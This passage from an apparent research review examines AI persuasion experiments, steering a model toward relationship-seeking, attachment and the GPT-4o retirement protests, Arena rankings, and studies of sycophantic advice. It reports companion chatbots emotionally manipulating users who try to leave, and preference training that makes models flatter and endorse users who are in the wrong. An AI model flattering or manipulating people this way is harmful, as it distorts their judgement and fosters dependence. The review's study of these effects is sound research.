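When Hölbling and colleagues also allowed for topic and conversation format, they did find significant differences between model families. But in this analysis, GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the more capable GPT-4 models, and GPT-4 models were more persuasive than Claude. The researchers warn that the analysis may overfit, or describe quirks of these 12 estimates. That seems quite likely, because it had six coefficients to estimate.

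### The case that capability drives persuasion

Chen, Kalla and Le, by contrast, argue from their results that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as human-made videos and campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the newer models averaged 20.3 points on the tuition policy, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

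Together with the effect of size in open models, this is a serious argument that capability matters to persuasion. Anyone who claims otherwise has to explain why small models do worse even with the same post-training, and why newer models beat advertisements that older ones only matched.

However, more than capability changed between the two sets of experiments. The earlier prompts told the model to use simple language, listen actively and build rapport, whereas the later ones either gave no advice or told it to use information. The chatbots also wrote far more in the later experiments. The median conversation contained 258 words from the chatbot in the first earlier experiment and 281 in the second, compared with 614 in August 2025 and 757 in November. If people respond to the amount of information they get, longer replies could account for part of the improvement.

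August and November are more closely comparable, since the prompts were of the same two types. On arguments against raising the minimum wage, Claude went from 15.9 to 16.2 points, Gemini from 14.1 to 13.4 and GPT from 11.7 to 14.0. These changes don't look large, even though Chen, Kalla and Le describe the later models as strikingly more capable. But Grok 4, which wasn't upgraded, fell from 12.7 to 10.2, so the November participants may have been harder to persuade. All of them supported the increase beforehand, compared with most in August. Relative to Grok, the three upgraded models gained 3.1 points on average, with a margin of error of about 4.

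Tests with simulated users show a clearer link. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models try to persuade Llama 3.1 8B over three rounds. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27 points on a seven-point scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62, while the other four models moved it by 0.44 or less. Size alone did not explain the differences, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did barely better than one with 8 billion (0.44 and 0.42). In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which also used a simulated listener, two models with only 32 billion parameters were among the best persuaders.

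The listener mattered at least as much as the persuader. When Cheng and You used a Mistral model as the listener, a Llama model with just 3 billion parameters moved it by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the original listener. If simulated listeners differ this much, at least some of them must be poor substitutes for people.

### How capability can matter without ordering the leaders

The evidence fits together if capability raises the general level of persuasion while post-training and prompts scatter models around that level. In the simplest version,

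**persuasive effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation) + *t***

where *a* is a constant and *t* is whatever post-training adds or subtracts. The largest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested took about 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest. By this formula, size is worth about 7.6 points across the whole range, which is far more than any other change they tried. But Grok 3 took only about 12 times as much as GPT-4o, which is worth 1.7 points. A difference in post-training like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would wipe that out.

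Suppose that *t* varies from model to model along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, close to the spread among the four models in the last experiment. The chance that the larger of two models is also the more persuasive is then

**P = Φ(1.59 × log₁₀ *k* / (1.5 × √2))**

where *k* is the ratio of their computation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

| Ratio of computation (*k*) | Chance that the larger model persuades more |
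|---|---|
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

Given these experimental figures, someone choosing between a model that runs on a laptop and the best commercial one can be fairly confident about which will persuade more. But if they were choosing between two leading models, and one used twice as much computation as the other, the narrow-range problem would make their guess only a little better than a coin toss.

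The calculation assumes that post-training is unrelated to size, which may be wrong. Companies with the most computing power might also have the best post-training, in which case size would predict more than the table suggests. Or they might train their largest models to be more cautious about pushing opinions, in which case size would predict less. Post-training also raises benchmark scores, so computation is an imperfect proxy for benchmark rank, and nobody knows whether learning to solve harder physics problems makes a model more persuasive on a topic like taxes.

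### People have to choose to listen

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to take part. Outside a survey, people have to receive a political message before they can accept or reject it, and most people are busy with other things. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but these may be the ones people are least willing to sit through voluntarily.

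Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign could expand its advertising much more easily than it could find more people willing to talk to a chatbot. These estimates come from simulations based on the older Claude models. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per voter without making it any easier to find people willing to talk to it.

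People who do start a conversation may also discount what the model says. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The warning did not change the model's capability, and a politician could give the same warning to millions of people at once.

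The experiments with paid participants measure the effect per exposure, which is only one term in the accounting formula. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.6 times as persuasive as Grok 4. If the conversations were otherwise alike, Grok 4 would have the same total effect with about 60% more of them.

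## Warmth, relationship-seeking and attachment

The models in the persuasion experiments differed in size, training and manner, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on attachment that came much closer to changing manner alone. The researchers made five versions of a single model, from cold to very friendly, and had people in the UK talk to them for a month.

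The study varied relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a personal bond. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and past experiences, reveals more about "itself" as a conversation goes on, and seems invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

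### Five versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Like other language models, it passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at layer 31, so that the later layers worked from a shifted version:

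**h′ = h + λv**

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and positive values made the model friendlier.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm then adjusted *v* to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

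**−log σ(*d*β[Δ(seeking) − Δ(avoiding)])**

Δ is the change in the log-probability of a reply when the algorithm adds *d* times the vector, where *d* is randomly 1 or −1. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original. The quantity falls when adding the vector (*d* = 1) favours the friendly reply, or when subtracting it (*d* = −1) favours the cold one. A single vector therefore works in both directions without changing the model's parameters.

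The trial used steering because users can get a model to abandon a prompt telling it to be warm, although a prompt would have been easier to write. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. However, that test used a stronger steering setting than the trial did.

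Before the trial, 297 people rated conversations with the model at different steering strengths (λ). They rated it as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while their ratings of its coherence showed no significant trend. Kirk and colleagues also ran 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of grade-school maths problems and two coding tests. At the steering strengths used in the trial, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. Capability is therefore an unlikely explanation for any differences in how the five versions affected people.

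Sycophancy was the exception, rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used less extreme values of λ, but its friendlier versions were probably also more agreeable, so some of their effects may come from agreement rather than warmth.

### A month of conversations

The main trial began with a sample of 2,028 adults matched to the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. It randomized which version of the model each person talked to, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

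The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Finds the model engaging | +7.40 |
| Likes the model | +5.44 |
| Finds the model helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| Feels that the model understands them | +10.34 |
| Relies on the model or its advice | +2.71 |
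| Feels comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Sees the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Feels that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.01 |

People found the friendly and cold versions equally helpful, which fits with their similar benchmark scores. But friendliness affected how sad people were when the week's conversations ended, which was the trial's main measure of attachment. It also affected how they thought of the model, though most still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. After a month with a friendlier version, people were somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems in general really are conscious (by 4.93 points). A single session did not have this effect.

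Memory mattered much less. Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but this had almost no effect on how much they liked it. Friendlier versions also made people think the model remembered them when it had no memory.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower for the friendlier model at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also used a judge model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, which rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, between the unsteered Llama and the version with the largest effects. However, that comparison is based on single replies to test prompts, and people might respond differently to a more capable model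 with the same manner.

The trial shows that a company can considerably change a model's emotional effects without much changing its leaderboard position. Because the trial held capability roughly constant, it can't rule out that capability also affects attachment. A stronger model might be wittier or follow a complicated family quarrel more closely.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop being enjoyable. Kirk and colleagues suspected that relationship-seeking models might cause a milder version of this.

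In the first session, people found the friendlier versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, this advantage had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the colder versions more engaging.

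People came to want the conversations more. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.92 points per week, and it rose faster with friendlier versions of the model. At the same time, they felt less and less that the model understood them, whereas in a good friendship the sense of being understood usually deepens even as the novelty wears off.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. They were also about to lose a paid daily activity, which may have made some of them sad. Everyone received the same pay, though, so that loss can't easily explain why sadness rose more steeply with friendlier versions.

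To avoid relying entirely on what people said, the researchers offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model at the end, which took extra time. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session, where roughly 28% accepted. This comparison is weaker than those within each trial because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. Within the main trial, acceptance rates did not differ significantly on average between the friendlier and colder versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

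Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how much their liking and wanting of the model changed over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is lower than chance would produce. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both changes. The lower figure means that liking and wanting mostly moved together. The difference between versions is more informative. About one more person showed both changes for every 23 who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and about one more for every 11 when the friendlier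 version was combined with emotional topics.

### Does companionship improve wellbeing?

People felt slightly better (by 2.53 points) right after talking to a friendlier version than after talking to a colder one, although this benefit also faded. After four weeks, friendliness had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a score based on mood, anxiety and depression (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimate for social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a small effect.

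People who discussed their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so discussing policy may have helped, rather than discussing emotions causing harm.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a similar trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had run with nearly 1,000 people over 28 days. The researchers paid participants $100 and assigned them a text chatbot, a chatbot with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice. They also assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or no particular topic. The main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

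All participants used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so this trial also varied manner and topic rather than capability. But the effects of voice and topic were small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. The clearest pattern was that heavier users finished the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. Participants largely chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

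In both trials, a month with a friendlier chatbot did not make people noticeably happier. Their results differ on whether a chatbot's manner affects dependence. One possible reason is that the OpenAI and MIT trial changed the voice's manner with instructions, which may be a weaker treatment than the steering vector Kirk and colleagues used. Another is that the OpenAI and MIT trial used a scale of emotional dependence adapted from research on human relationships, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked whether people were sad that the conversations were over. People can be a little sad about that without depending on a chatbot.

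Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so neither can show whether chatbots are better than nothing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews several studies that made other comparisons. De Freitas's own earlier experiments found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief came back each day for a week but did not build up. It seemed to depend mainly on whether people felt heard, rather than on how well the chatbot conversed.

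Other comparisons are less favorable to chatbots. In one trial that De Freitas describes, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In another, 183 people either talked to a chatbot or played word games for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their social lives. In a six-week study of students, a companion app designed for wellness improved wellbeing, but the comparison group received no app, so any pleasant daily activity might have had the same effect.

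Longer studies raise the possibility of harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study was observational, and people who are withdrawing from their friends for other reasons may also turn to a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other.

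### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case of attachment to a model began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 scored higher on capability benchmarks, and OpenAI presented it as its most advanced model. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since ChatGPT's first.

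Protests began within hours and soon had a hashtag, #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

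Users who selected the restored GPT-4o did not always get responses from it. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to a different model partway through a conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional. People who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support were therefore among those most likely to be switched to another model.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a new revolt, partly over the newer model's comparatively cold personality, and Wu's count of protest posts peaked around the retirement date. Developers could still use versions of GPT-4o through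 the API.

### What the protesters said they missed

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found that about 27% expressed a relationship with the model, for example by describing it as a companion. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and 6% expressed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

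Some users said a more capable model was no reason to switch. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote, before complaining about its personality. Others said it wasn't smarter in any way that mattered to them, and found it less creative and less reliable for their work.

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest. Paying customers especially objected that OpenAI had removed a tool they had chosen. Lai's evidence is an association between the words people used to describe the change and how they framed their complaints, so it can't establish what caused the protest. But it suggests that the backlash might have been much smaller if OpenAI had released the same model and kept the old one available.

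The posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's later study covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories. Of the posts with enough content to analyse, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The table shows how common each reason was, counting up to two per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
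|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Relationships were the most common reason in both studies, but most posts gave other reasons or none. The people in Wu's study wrote about ten posts each on average, so the percentages also give more weight to the campaigners who posted most.

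Reddit posts show the reactions of people who had not joined a campaign. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% in the month before GPT-5's release to 33% in the month after. When Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%.

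Replika's makers took away a form of intimacy rather than introducing a supposedly better model, yet Replika and ChatGPT users alike described their chatbot as "gone" or as having turned into someone else. This similarity makes it less likely that the ChatGPT protest was only about technical faults in GPT-5, though faults may have contributed.

### Had the empathy really gone?

Many protesters said that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the AI. Running each script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini produced 2,100 replies. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 against criteria based on clinical psychology.

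| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models' differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but their differences in recognising crises and giving safe advice were. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures, whereas GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to offer advice that might be better left to a professional, and in the conversation about panic attacks it scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy.

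This study helps check the protesters' claims but doesn't settle them. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, and used the API, where models can behave quite differently than in the app. OpenAI never released a fixed API version of the later GPT-4o that people had been using in ChatGPT, so the GPT-4o tested may not have been quite the one the protesters missed. All three models were also instructed to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. Average empathy scores were close to 9 out of 10, leaving little room for one model to stand out.

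A more basic problem is that empathy and relationship-seeking are different qualities. A model can acknowledge someone's grief without joking, claiming to have feelings or acting like an old friend. If GPT-4o did those things more than GPT-5, its users could have lost something real that an empathy score would not measure. OpenAI had tried to change this side of the model. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had a reputation for flattery, especially after an update in April 2025, and some users may have experienced it as warmth.

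### How much a vocal minority can show

When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Health Tech World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at about 810 million people a week. The 0.1% share of that audience is 810,000 people, though the daily number would have been smaller because not everyone uses ChatGPT every day. Even so, the 6,270 authors in Wu's study were probably a small fraction of the people who still chose the model.

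The 0.1% also understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could select a model (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If we assume that one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o over the default, and ChatGPT might switch them to another model anyway. Some of the most attached users may have left by then.

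Yet even 2% would mean that nearly everyone who could have kept GPT-4o used something else. Most people apparently weren't attached to this particular model strongly enough to choose it over the default. Some of those who stayed may have done so because it suited their prompts and working habits. But people could also have been attached to ChatGPT in general and kept talking to whichever model was behind it.

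A small group adds little to total influence unless the effect on each member is very large. In the accounting formula, moving 810,000 people by 50 points on some emotional scale is equivalent to moving 810 million people by 0.05 points, though few people would consider those outcomes equally serious. Among the ChatGPT posts on Reddit that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 15% also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses, and Reddit users are not typical of the public, but the posts are still a reason to look at the people most affected as well as the average.

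The protesters also influenced OpenAI. The company brought back a model it had retired and says it adjusted the personality of later ones in response to feedback from some subscribers, so a small number of users helped change how ChatGPT responds to everyone else.

The protests over GPT-4o's removal are weaker evidence about capability than Kirk and colleagues' trial. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in both ability and manner, and OpenAI introduced it suddenly while removing GPT-4o. Counting posts can't separate the effects of these changes, and nobody had measured the protesters' attachment beforehand. The case does show that some of the heaviest users can find a higher-scoring model a worse companion.

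### Attachment, addiction or habit

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas argues that they show the four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment between people: users try to stay close to the chatbot, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain confidence from it in the rest of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the last sign is the most tentative.

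His strongest evidence comes from users of Replika, a companion app, who said they felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about, though less than the loss of a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be at losing other products, so the mourning they expected seems to be more than a customer's annoyance. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. People who want a companion are more likely to choose a companion app, so the difference may be due as much to the users as to the products.

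The idea that people become addicted to chatbots is more disputed. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Their main objection is that there is too little evidence that users suffer harmful consequences or cannot function normally. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day does not necessarily have a disorder.

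Some research treats attachment as part of addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment to AI systems together with difficulty stopping. The review of mental health harms warns that questionnaires about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer who can't work when ChatGPT is down might score as dependent without feeling attached to it.

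*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion AIs change or disappear, also concludes that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with that conclusion. They studied the general population, found no measurable harm to wellbeing from a friendlier model, and note that severe dependency would involve people continuing to use a model despite harm. Their trial can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, because such harm would barely change averages over hundreds of participants.

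Time spent with a chatbot is not a reliable sign of attachment either. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One chatbot told a user that it existed solely for them, and another described grabbing the user's wrist. These tactics kept people talking longer, even in a sample from the general population, most of whom presumably had no bond with the chatbot. De Freitas thinks the tactics work by making people feel responsible for a character that seems to be in distress. If so, a company could lengthen conversations without making its chatbot more capable or more enjoyable to talk to.

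## Flattery and the limits of user ratings

Asking users which model they prefer avoids some of the problems with capability benchmarks, because people judge answers to their own questions and consider a model's manner as well as its accuracy. If people are most affected by the models they like best, these ratings could predict influence better than scores on a physics benchmark.

### How votes become a rank

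The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of its voters, describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes that one model is better, that the two are tied or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway it.

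Some models face stronger opponents than others, so counting wins would be unfair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, *a* and *b*:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))**

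The software picks the ratings that make the actual votes as probable as possible. If model A is rated 1,300 and model B is rated 1,200, A should win 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%, of the votes that aren't ties. With a lead of 20 points, it should win only 53%.

Adding 100 points to every rating would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the ratings show only how models compare with one another. If every company made its model more flattering to the same degree, the leaderboard might not change, however much users were affected.

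The ratings also average over people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out that rankings like Arena's rest on the implicit assumption that users share the same preferences. If half of the voters chose a warm model over a blunt one 90% of the time and the other half chose the blunt one just as often, the two models would have equal ratings, even though most voters would clearly prefer one of them.

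### Style and selective testing

The researchers who ran Arena wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that adjusting the ratings for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists changed the order, so part of what voters had rewarded was presentation. Arena later made a similar adjustment for how positive an answer sounds, but warned that cheerful answers might also be better, which votes alone can't determine.

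Presentation can affect ratings more than accuracy does. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

These adjustments help Arena measure substance better, but they could make it less useful for predicting influence. People using an app get the headings and the cheerful tone along with the facts, and all of these may affect how they respond.

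Companies can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised for human preference. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the complaint by Arena's operators that Meta should have made this clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a broader problem in which some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The most extreme case it found was a company that had tested 27 versions. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

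Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. Arena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for. But it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

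The two estimates describe different situations. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires versions whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance would produce if all the versions were equally good. If the versions really differ, much of the gain is real, because the chosen version does win more votes. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. But a company could also search for the version people find most appealing without making the model any more capable.

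### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers also use people's choices between pairs of answers in post-training, to build a reward model. It gives each answer a score *r*, and its own training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

**−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))**

Here σ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to answers instead of models. Next, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

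The reward model has no information about why people preferred an answer. Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with them over an otherwise equally good one that doesn't. The reward model will then give agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. If that penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time.

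These numbers are invented, and developers normally reward other things too, such as correct answers, which can limit flattery. But the example shows how training can turn a slight preference among users into a strong habit in a model. This may not take much data. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting preferences, found that a reward model could pick up a significant bias when less than 1% of its training data favoured a particular format.

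### What flattering advice does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal disputes, all by writers whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

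Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such advice. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One of these also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

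The table shows the difference the flattering replies made, in points on a scale of 0 to 7 for trust and 1 to 7 for the rest.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
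| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This helps separate the effect of flattery from that of friendliness, which increased together in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Participants rated a reply more highly when they thought a human had written it, but it affected their judgement no more than one they attributed to an AI.

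The comparison was stark, though. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told the other chatbot in the real-conflict experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People's preference for the chatbot that took their side is hardly surprising. Everyone got one kind of advice or the other, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also can't show which chatbot moved people further from where they started, which a forecast of influence would need to predict.

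### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot and with no chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In their longest study, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot.

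People who used the flattering version came closer to being as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than with the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that finding needs repeating. They had also chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

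Flattery had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that criticism from the non-flattering chatbot in their study may have produced part of the effect they found.

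*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that flattery pushes people further towards what they already think. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

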